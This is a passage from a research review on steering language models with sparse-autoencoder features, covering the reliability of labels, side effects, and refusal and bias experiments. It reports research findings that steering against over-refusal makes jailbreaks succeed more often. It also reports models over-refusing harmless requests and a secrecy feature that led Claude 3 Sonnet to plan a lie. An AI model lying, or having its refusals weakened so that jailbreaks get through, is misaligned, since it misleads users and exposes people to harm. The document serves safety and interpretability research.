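Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both, and even those often steered towards a neighbouring word: a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "enter" made it write "into". High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic placed its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, tended to score low on both. They could still be useful, because both scores are based on particular tokens and an abstract feature might change a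 reply without favouring any fixed list of words.

On the *AxBench* concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1. The remaining features averaged 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* had reported. Their claim of a nearly threefold improvement rests on this comparison. But when they repeated the test without dropping any features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, higher than *AxBench* had reported, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with these scores, selection improved results by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. They also took the rival methods' scores from *AxBench* without rerunning them, which makes their conclusion that selected features compete with supervised methods less secure. Prompting still scored far higher, at about 1.07 in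 both layers.

Selecting features by output score also raises the average result without improving any individual feature. In the sample from all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. If a developer's only deception feature is among them, the score is a useful warning, but the developer still has no feature to replace it.

### Better labels

In their May 2026 rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if that share passed a threshold. They then matched features to tags using an F1 score adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with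 output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches.

They steered two layers of Gemma 2 9B with these features and tuned each feature's strength on 20 instructions. On several forums, the average score was about the same as *AxBench*'s figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. On the concept rating alone, features scored nearly as high as prompting. In one example, with a feature for alcohol amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply a good score, 1.5 out of 2.

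Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, whereas *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. In any case, strength does not seem to explain the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the poor scores *AxBench* reported. The choice of features and labels must therefore account for most of the improvement.

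More surprisingly, removing the output score from their procedure made little difference. They had chosen features almost entirely by what activated them, and the features still had the effects their labels described. The apparent contradiction with Arad and colleagues probably arises because the two teams looked at different kinds of feature. To match a tag, a feature had to be active on at least 5% of the tokens in a post, which favours topics over single words. The next word in a post about baseball is likely to be about baseball, so a direction that represents the topic also helps to predict words on that topic, whereas a direction that represents the word "primary" helps to predict a different word.

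The comparison with LoRA needs some caution because *AxBench* measured LoRA on Neuronpedia's labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured features on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the labels, apparently because the tags were easier for the model to understand, and LoRA might also have scored higher on them. The judge probably underrated the features. It gave a concept rating of 0 to a reply steered towards Spain, even though the model had started writing in Spanish.

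The bigger limitation is that the rebuttal scores only the 50 best matches from SAEs with about 131,000 features each. It is good evidence that some features do what an accurate label suggests, but it doesn't show how many concepts have such a feature, or whether deception is one of them. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same approach with a different collection of SAEs. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it of limited use in production, though helpful for checking labels in research. They also consider prompting an unfair comparison because developers train models to follow prompts, but that training is a reason to use prompts to control a production model.

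### Interpretability scores

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can choose an SAE by its interpretability scores instead of testing features one by one. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. To score steering, they applied the *AxBench* procedure to 100 features from each SAE.

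The two rankings of SAEs had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.298, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared or possibly reversed among those with many active features. Average steering scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17, about the same as in *AxBench*, so the original result was not specific to one published collection of SAEs.

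Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This measure ignores the feature's label and whether the probability rises or falls. Selecting features this way still raised average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40, from 0.23 to 0.29 with selection by output score. That suggests many features had scored badly because they did very little, rather than because they did something unexpected. The improvement is probably overstated, because the team tried several groups of high-ranking features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

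Among the selected features, interpretability no longer predicted steering ($\tau$ = 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a clearly interpretable feature steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE. But developers can't assume that an SAE with a high interpretability score will be good for steering.

### Labels that mislead

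Averages don't show how individual labels go wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs, and much of the replication worked. Amplifying a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and the feature also responded to mentions of coffee in German and Japanese. Features for sadness and for lists steered the model as their labels suggested.

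Another feature, in layer 29, is labelled "references to coffee" but is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". What the feature detects matches what it causes, and only the label is wrong. The passages used for labelling presumably mentioned coffee much more often than coffins. Someone could have caught the error by testing the feature on unrelated words that contain "coff".

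A feature labelled as relating to pigeons and airborne topics shows the other kind of failure. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", but amplifying it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and increasing the strength fivefold did not produce a pigeon. A tennis feature did work, but only above a certain strength. At a low setting, it changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and at twice that setting to tennis. A developer who tried only the lower setting would have wrongly concluded that the feature did not work.

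Ronge and colleagues also found that features with similar labels can behave differently. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects. For five coffee features in layer 18, the team chose ten terms to fit each label, but the features were generally not most active on their own terms. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that failures are easy to find. Anthropic has itself reported one, in which amplifying a feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured bias.

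A feature's label can also describe its effect at some steering strengths but not others. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is active when the model denies having thoughts or feelings. The unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of replies to questions such as whether it was sentient. The feature does not simply cause disclaimers, because amplifying it lowered that rate to 34% at a setting of 500 and to zero at 1,000, and the model began to write as a contemplative philosopher. Strongly suppressing the feature also removed nearly all disclaimers.

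The evidence from Qwen is weaker than these figures suggest, because only 12 of 96 replies at the setting of 500 were free of heavy repetition. A standard check for broken text missed the repetition entirely. A feature in Gemma 2 2B is a cleaner case. Suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of replies, as its label suggested, but it also raised the share of replies using a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these replies were intact. The paper then screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent case, largely because the text broke down at the strengths where a change of voice might have appeared. Changes like this may therefore be rare, but developers can rule them out only by testing the feature at every strength they plan to use.

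### Directions built for steering

If detecting a concept and producing it need different directions, researchers can learn a direction for each. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and continuing a repeated sequence. Each task used pairs of possible next tokens in the same context.

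They built one kind of direction by subtracting average activations, as with an ordinary contrastive vector. For the pronoun task, they had to record these activations after the model had read "he" or "she", because the two versions of the text are identical up to that point. The resulting direction encodes which pronoun the model has just read, but steering has to influence the pronoun before the model writes it. They built the other kind by averaging the difference between the gradients for the two pronouns at the token before the pronoun. According to the formula for small pushes, this is the better choice because, for a fixed length, $g_y \cdot d$ is largest when $d$ points along $g_y$.

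Contrastive vectors made from activations were best at detection, and gradient methods were best at steering. When Drechsel and Herbold could choose the best layer, adding an averaged gradient to the activations had about twice the effect of adding a contrastive vector. SAE features had the weakest effect, changing the probability of the target token by about 5 percentage points on average. They had selected those features for detection after the model had read the target token, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage. Selecting them on the preceding token raised the effect to 7.5 points, still well below that of the gradient methods. These results cover only a single next token, and a direction that is best for one token may not be best for a whole reply.

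Drechsel and Herbold picked one feature per concept, which may also be unfair to SAEs, because feature splitting can spread a concept over many features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) address this problem in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. Earlier methods rank features by how differently they respond to examples with and without a desired property, then steer with a weighted sum of the top hundred or more. Liu and colleagues found that replacing half of the top 100 with randomly chosen features ranked slightly lower sometimes worked better, so the ranking was missing useful features. Their method keeps the highest-ranked features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less similar ones less weight.

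On Llama 2 7B, the share of replies free of toxic language was 63% without steering, 68% with a contrastive vector and 81% with features chosen by the difference in their average activation. Adding those features' neighbours raised it to 85%. This was the largest gain from adding neighbours; the others, across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points. Feature sets usually beat the contrastive vector, but not when Gemma 2 2B was tested on conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

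This is some of the better evidence that SAEs can improve steering, since the contrastive vectors came from the same kind of labelled examples. It doesn't support relying on feature labels, because Liu and colleagues never used them to choose features. They used the SAE to filter a contrast, keeping only the parts that seemed relevant.

### When a label may be trusted

A label is most trustworthy when it names a broad topic and someone has checked it on varied text, including text where the feature should be inactive. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that amplifying a feature with such a label will usually bring up the topic. Labels that name single words are much less reliable, particularly in early layers, where steering tends to produce whatever normally follows the word. Either kind of label is worth a quick test. The output score requires only one steered run on a short prompt,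 and trying a range of strengths on a few dozen prompts would expose features like the one for tennis.

Labels that describe conduct, such as deception or flattery, are harder to trust. *AxBench* and the studies based on it reward a reply for including a concept, so a deception feature could get full marks by making the model write about liars, whether or not it makes the model lie. Anthropic's secrecy feature did lead Claude 3 Sonnet to plan a lie, but no comparable study has measured how often conduct features work this way. The benchmark scores also come from amplifying features, while the main safety use would be suppressing them. Mistakes are harder to notice with suppression, because a model that has stopped saying "coffin" gives no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

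To answer these doubts about a particular feature, a developer can test it on examples of the behaviour. This is hardest when nobody has examples, which is also when SAEs have their clearest advantage over other methods.

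## Side effects on unrelated behaviour

Steering a feature may change behaviour other than its target, and tests of the target behaviour alone would miss this. For example, a model steered to be more agreeable might also become easier to trick. Much of the appeal of feature steering is that it should cause fewer side effects than cruder methods, because an SAE separates a concept from the rest of the activation before anyone adjusts it.

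### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is *specific* if it changes its target and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that most papers on steering check this only through fluency or exam-style benchmarks, if they check it at all. They propose testing three kinds of specificity:

- *general*: the steered model still writes fluently and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic;
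- *control*: closely related behaviour that the developer wants to keep stays the same;
- *robust*: that related behaviour also stays the same when conditions change, for instance when a user tries to manipulate the model.

The main example is over-refusal. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a request for help with a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer more of these harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones, including those that use a jailbreak.

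Goyal and Daumé steered four open chat models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They tested five steering methods but left out SAEs because others had reported poor results with them. One method was an ordinary contrastive vector. Another, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for over-refusal and removes its component along the direction for genuine refusal. The training examples for every method included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. For the jailbreak test, they put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table shows results for four of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B; the fifth did not reduce over-refusal on the harder test set. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier gave the replies.

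| Method | Alarming but harmless requests answered (hard set) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

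With partial orthogonalisation, the model's safety score drops from 0.55 to 0.30 when a jailbreak precedes the request, and the other methods do about as badly. The model still answers nearly all the harmless requests, its knowledge is unchanged, and it refuses plain harmful requests, so someone who saw only those results would probably approve the method for use. The safety losses were smaller in the other three models but present in all of them.

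To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones. A second experiment gave a similar result. Steering made models favour the text in a prompt over memory when the two conflicted. They could still answer from memory when there was no text, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily.

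### Why one direction moves many behaviours

The estimate for small pushes in the previous section applies to anything the model computes after the steered layer. If $q$ is such a quantity, for example the activation of a later feature or the log-probability of a wrong answer, then

$$q(x + \alpha d_j) - q(x) \approx \alpha\, \nabla q(x) \cdot d_j$$

where $\nabla q(x)$ is the gradient of $q$. To avoid side effects, even for small pushes, $d_j$ would have to be at right angles to the gradient of every quantity that the developer wants to keep. Superposition makes this very unlikely, because it leaves directions overlapping.

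For unrelated concepts the overlap is small. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. Clamping a feature to ten times its highest natural activation $m$, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, therefore shifts the reading along a random direction by about $0.16m$. Related concepts can overlap far more. With a cosine of 0.3 the shift is $3m$, so if the related concept has a similar natural maximum, later layers get a reading three times that maximum even when the text has nothing to do with the concept. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) explains side effects between whole categories of behaviour in the same way: the categories share subspaces, or sets of directions, so steering one moves others.

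Strong steering also causes damage that has little to do with overlap. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. If a push is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original, so rescaling weakens the signal in every direction perpendicular to the push by 29%. The steered activation may also be unlike anything the later layers were trained on, so there is no particular reason to expect them to respond sensibly.

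A control experiment in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) suggests that this general damage is a large part of the total. The paper steers a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a contrastive vector meant to make it rely more on the text in its prompt, then repeats the test with a random vector of matching size. At all five strengths, the random vector changed next-token probabilities 54–60% as much as the contrastive vector did, measured by KL divergence. Some of the contrastive vector's effect was intended, so general damage may account for an even larger share of the unwanted change. An SAE that found perfectly separate directions would not remove this damage.

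### Anthropic's study of social bias

Five months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic tested how far steering a feature in the same model affected unrelated behaviour. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views, from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE. The team varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and ran every test on every feature, to detect effects on topics with no obvious connection to it.

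Two of the tests measured ability: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy in either test, but accuracy dropped steeply outside that range. The team was surprised that the range was about the same for all 29 features. This would make sense if the damage depended more on steering strength than on what the feature represented, as the random-vector experiment also suggests. If these strengths are multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier work, the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 was well outside this range.

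The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how responses get worse as steering gets stronger. The model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" was amplified. Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". At a strength of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and a short comment on the number of women in nursing. At 12, it went off topic and rambled about men going into elementary teaching.

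The bias tests used steering strengths between −5 and 5 and measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenarios. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, the reversal mentioned in the previous section, and the age bias score by 13%. The feature therefore affected an apparently unrelated bias more than the one named in its label, at strengths that had little effect on the ability tests.

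Results for political questions were similar. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points over the same range, and a feature for left-wing politics lowered it by 47. Both effects were in the expected direction, but the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised it by only 3.9. Someone choosing between these two features by label to influence answers about immigration would have picked the one with the smaller effect.

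It is debatable whether this is a fault in the feature. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are more likely to want less immigration, and a model trained on their writing has presumably learned the connection. Prompting had a similar side effect. Durmus gave Claude 3 Sonnet five instructions that ranged from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers from 16% to 51%. Anti-immigration answers therefore varied half as much as anti-abortion answers (35 points against 70), compared with 43% as much when the feature was used (21.6 points against 50). The prompts also affected immigration answers erratically. Strong support for abortion rights produced anti-immigration answers 41% of the time, and milder support only 16%.

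Prompting also has unwanted effects outside politics. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that language models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal, even though the request did not mention formality. Newer and larger models were not much better at avoiding such effects. Feature steering should therefore be expected to have no worse side effects than the alternatives, rather than none at all.

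The study's most hopeful result was that amplifying either of two features, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories. Compared with no steering, setting the multiple perspectives feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ held steady with this feature and dropped slightly with the neutrality feature.

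BBQ's answer options may explain some of this. The model can answer that a question can't be settled from the scenario, which is correct for some questions and wrong for others. A feature that made the model choose this answer more often would lower measured bias whether or not the model had become fairer, and would somewhat reduce accuracy. Features for political neutrality are another reason for caution. One of them raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. "Neutral" here seems to mean choosing each side equally often, which few developers would want on every topic. The same feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points, while a written instruction to take a balanced view of immigration left anti-immigration answers at 24%.

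Contrastive vectors can also lower bias scores. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed eight vectors from BBQ training questions, each for one kind of bias, and report average improvements of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. The vectors also beat prompting. The smaller gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement was specific to BBQ. The same could be true of Anthropic's two features, since the team tested their effect on social bias only on BBQ.

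Anthropic lists several limits of its study. All the tests were multiple choice, so they show little about open conversation. The team estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so the results are noisy and could hide small losses of ability inside the safe range. They steered the user's text as well as the model's reply, so amplifying a bias feature may have made the model misread the question. Steering only the reply might produce cleaner results. The study tested 29 features out of millions, chosen for their topics, which is too few to establish how typical the results are. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

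### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Anthropic's study measured bias and opinions. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make a model safer. This is probably the published test closest to the use that alignment researchers have in mind. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already gone through extensive safety training, and an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer.

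To find their feature without labels, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, recorded the features active during its refusal, and kept those active on at least two tokens, which left fewer than 100. They then clamped candidates to 12 and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe requests most consistently. In the main tests, they clamped it to 10 as a compromise or to 12 for maximum safety.

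| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
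| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The safety gains are impressive for a feature found with a single prompt about firebombs. Steering with it also reduced other kinds of harmful responses and made the model more resistant to Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. On Wild Guard, a set of prompts that includes many disguised requests, steering did much better than a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying. The system prompt, however, did better against Crescendo and hardly affected scores on the ability tests.

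Amplifying refusal would be expected to make the model refuse more safe requests, but its loss of ability is more surprising. The team looked for refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers and found none, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. Steering gave it a strong bias towards answer C on MMLU. Scores fell in every broad category, including innocuous subjects such as mathematics. The steering procedure added the reconstruction error back, so poor reconstruction can't explain the lower scores.

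O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the drop in benchmark scores came from a general limitation of feature steering, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. They had amplified another feature, which made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy whatever the prompt. The model's output included the false claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark scores fell by as much as with the refusal feature, and sometimes by more.

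That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Both features came from the same small SAE, and both were active in the same refusal. O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare them with a random vector of the same size, so the damage may have little to do with features. A first test on Llama 3.1 8B makes it less likely that Phi-3 Mini is a special case. Amplifying refusal in Llama raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

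Phi-3 Mini seems to have had no safe range like Claude 3 Sonnet's. Its replies mostly began to change only when the clamped value passed 10, and by 12 its MMLU score had fallen by about half. This may be because its SAE had 24,576 features, compared with 34 million for Claude's, so each feature may represent a broader mixture of concepts. Both teams suggest that larger SAEs might allow more precise steering, but neither tested this.

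### Safety behaviours that move together

Benchmarks such as MMLU would have caught the problem in Phi-3 Mini, but they can miss other serious side effects. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of this question, found such cases. It measured how steering three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) towards answering harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less bias affected their behaviour on 17 datasets. None of the five steering methods tested uses an SAE. Two are based on removing a direction found by subtracting average activations (DIM and ACE), one adds a contrastive vector (CAA), and two find directions by other statistical means (PCA and LAT).

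They call the unintended change *entanglement* and define it as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{d \in P} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target category and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, and a moderate value can conceal a drastic change. With 16 datasets, for example, a change of 40 points in one and none in the others gives an entanglement of 10.

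Reasoning ability hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The biggest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattery and keeping users talking for longer than necessary, and in moral and political judgement. Entanglement for the worst-affected category exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. Sycophancy consistently increased when steering made models answer harmful requests. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

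Side effects varied even with the choice of steering method. Siu and colleagues tried to stop Llama from stating things unsupported by its training data, and both CAA and PCA succeeded. But PCA also made the model contradict its prompt less often, while CAA made it do so more often. So a developer can't measure the side effects of one honesty vector and assume that they apply to every other, and there is no obvious reason why SAE features should be an exception.

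These results cast doubt on Anthropic's safe range. Anthropic set its limits at the strengths where MMLU and PubMedQA scores began to fall, but knowledge and reasoning may be among the last things that moderate steering harms. The 13% rise in age bias occurred within the range.

Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li et al., ICML 2025 workshop) compared steering in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with steering in fine-tuned ones. It studied representation engineering, the broad family of methods that edit activations, rather than SAEs specifically. Steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. An overall bias score hid this difference. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning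 squeezes activations into fewer directions, which would increase the overlap between unrelated behaviours.

Developers nearly always fine-tune production models, so a test that finds no side effects in a pretrained model is weak evidence about the deployed version. A forum post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, quotes Anthropic's finding, from the system card for Claude Mythos, that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Side effects can presumably change too, in which case a developer would have to measure them again after each round of training.

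### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring the side effects of every candidate feature takes a lot of computation, because each feature needs many steered runs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examines whether statistics that take little computation can identify the features with fewer side effects in advance. The study covered 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), using existing SAEs of three different designs.

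Duan measured two things for each feature by adding its direction at the last token of many short Wikipedia passages. *Stability* is how consistently the feature pushes the output in the same direction. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens in passage $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the main version is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

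A value of 1 means the feature always pushes along the same line. *Collateral spread* is the number of other features in a later layer that move by more than a set threshold. Duan divides this number by the size of the effect on the output, because otherwise a feature that did nothing would get a perfect score.

The predictors included how tightly similar directions crowd around a feature's decoder direction, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affects token scores under the logit lens. These might work because, under the small-push estimate, a direction in a crowded region probably overlaps with the gradients of many later features. A regression on these statistics ranked features by collateral spread with a correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. In all four models, the statistics predicted side effects better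 on average than a feature's frequency or activation strength did.

For a practical test, Duan picked features that the regression had not seen and excluded those with unusually large or small predicted effects. Duan then used fresh passages to compare the features with the best and worst predictions.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect: predicted clean / messy |
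|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The method was useful in all four models, but what it improved varied, and the chosen features were better on both measures only in GPT-2. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while in Llama the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral spread. A developer would therefore have to refit the regression for each model, using features whose side effects had already been measured.

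It would probably also need refitting for each SAE. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs of 32,000 features with ones of 128,000, the statistics still predicted side effects, but with a smaller advantage over activation strength (0.27, down from 0.39). They also became less dependable for choosing features. Using them no longer reduced collateral spread but did improve stability, and only when Duan chose features by their direct effect on token scores. This comparison tests how well the predictions hold up, so it doesn't settle whether larger SAEs have fewer side effects, as Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues had hoped they would.

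The 26% reduction in collateral spread in Llama is encouraging because it took almost no computation. But even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only 0.22, so most of their effect on the output varied from one passage to another. The pushes were also tiny. Duan added the decoder direction once, at a single token, with a multiplier of 1, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen needed values in the hundreds in a different model. In GPT-2, doubling the strength weakened the advantage in collateral spread. Changes in other features are also only a proxy for changes in behaviour. It is not known whether the predictions would have flagged the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

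### Lower strength, better selection and steering only when needed

The obvious way to reduce side effects is to steer less. In the experiment on relying on the prompt, the KL divergence at strengths of 10, 20 and 40 was 0.019, 0.076 and 0.303, so it quadrupled each time the strength doubled. The small-push approximation predicts this, because KL divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows with the square of the strength. The target's log-probability changes in proportion to the strength, at least at first. Halving a small push therefore halves the change in the target's log-probability but cuts the KL divergence by three quarters. At a strength of 20, the vector helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none, and the drop in the MMLU score from 0.423 to 0.400 was within the noise.

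Phi-3 Mini shows the same pattern in an extreme form. Clamping the refusal feature to 10 lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 points and raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts by 32 points. Increasing the clamp from 10 to 12 lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points and raised refusals by only 5 more.

Lower strength doesn't help in the same way with a specific side effect that lies along the steering direction. If $t$ is the target and $q$ is something the developer wants to keep, the small-push estimate gives

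$$\frac{\text{change in } q}{\text{change in } t} \approx \frac{\alpha\, \nabla q \cdot d_j}{\alpha\, \nabla t \cdot d_j} = \frac{\nabla q \cdot d_j}{\nabla t \cdot d_j}$$

The ratio of harm to benefit doesn't depend on steering strength, so steering half as hard gives half the benefit and half the harm. O'Brien and colleagues' refusal rates fit this surprisingly well once they are converted to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which account for the fact that a rate can't exceed 100%. Clamping the feature to 10 raised the log-odds of refusal by 1.9 for unsafe prompts and 2.4 for safe ones. Clamping it to 12 raised them by 2.8 and 3.5. The increase for safe prompts was about 1.2 times the increase for unsafe ones at both settings. These are only two settings on one benchmark, but they suggest that the feature made the model more inclined to refuse everything, without making it any better at telling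 safe requests from unsafe ones. Goyal and Daumé's vectors seem to have had the opposite effect, making the model more willing to answer both harmless and disguised requests.

Changing that ratio requires steering in a different direction, which means selecting features better. Duan's results suggest that selection can reduce side effects modestly, and a method that picks features by correlation, covered below, is also reported to reduce them. But automatic selection can also go wrong. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a written goal such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples and chooses several features and their strengths. In a small comparison on ten goals and two Llama models, it lowered the coherence of replies by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, while adding the goal to the prompt left coherence intact and usually changed behaviour as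 much or more. One story that Auto Steer steered towards creativity ended up repeating the word "ideas". Combining the prompt with Auto Steer changed behaviour the most but still reduced coherence.

A third approach, *conditional steering*, applies the vector only to inputs that seem to need it. Siu and colleagues compared it with unrestricted steering and with their standard setting, which rejects any direction that changes the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering towards answering harmful requests was as effective as unrestricted steering, and its entanglement was close to that of the standard setting. It worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold. It also did not always prevent side effects on other behaviour.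 When the team used it to reduce hallucination in Llama, the model became partly jailbroken and much more openly biased.

Conditional steering shifts the difficulty from the vector to the detector that decides when to apply it. If the developer is amplifying refusal and the detector misses a disguised attack, the model is no less safe than it was without steering. But when the developer is reducing over-refusal, the vector helps any attacker whose jailbreak passes for a harmless request. For amplifying refusal, O'Brien and colleagues suggest applying the feature when a separate prompt classifier is uncertain. An ordinary linear classifier is likely to detect disguised requests better than a handful of SAE features, as Smith and colleagues found with Gemma 2.

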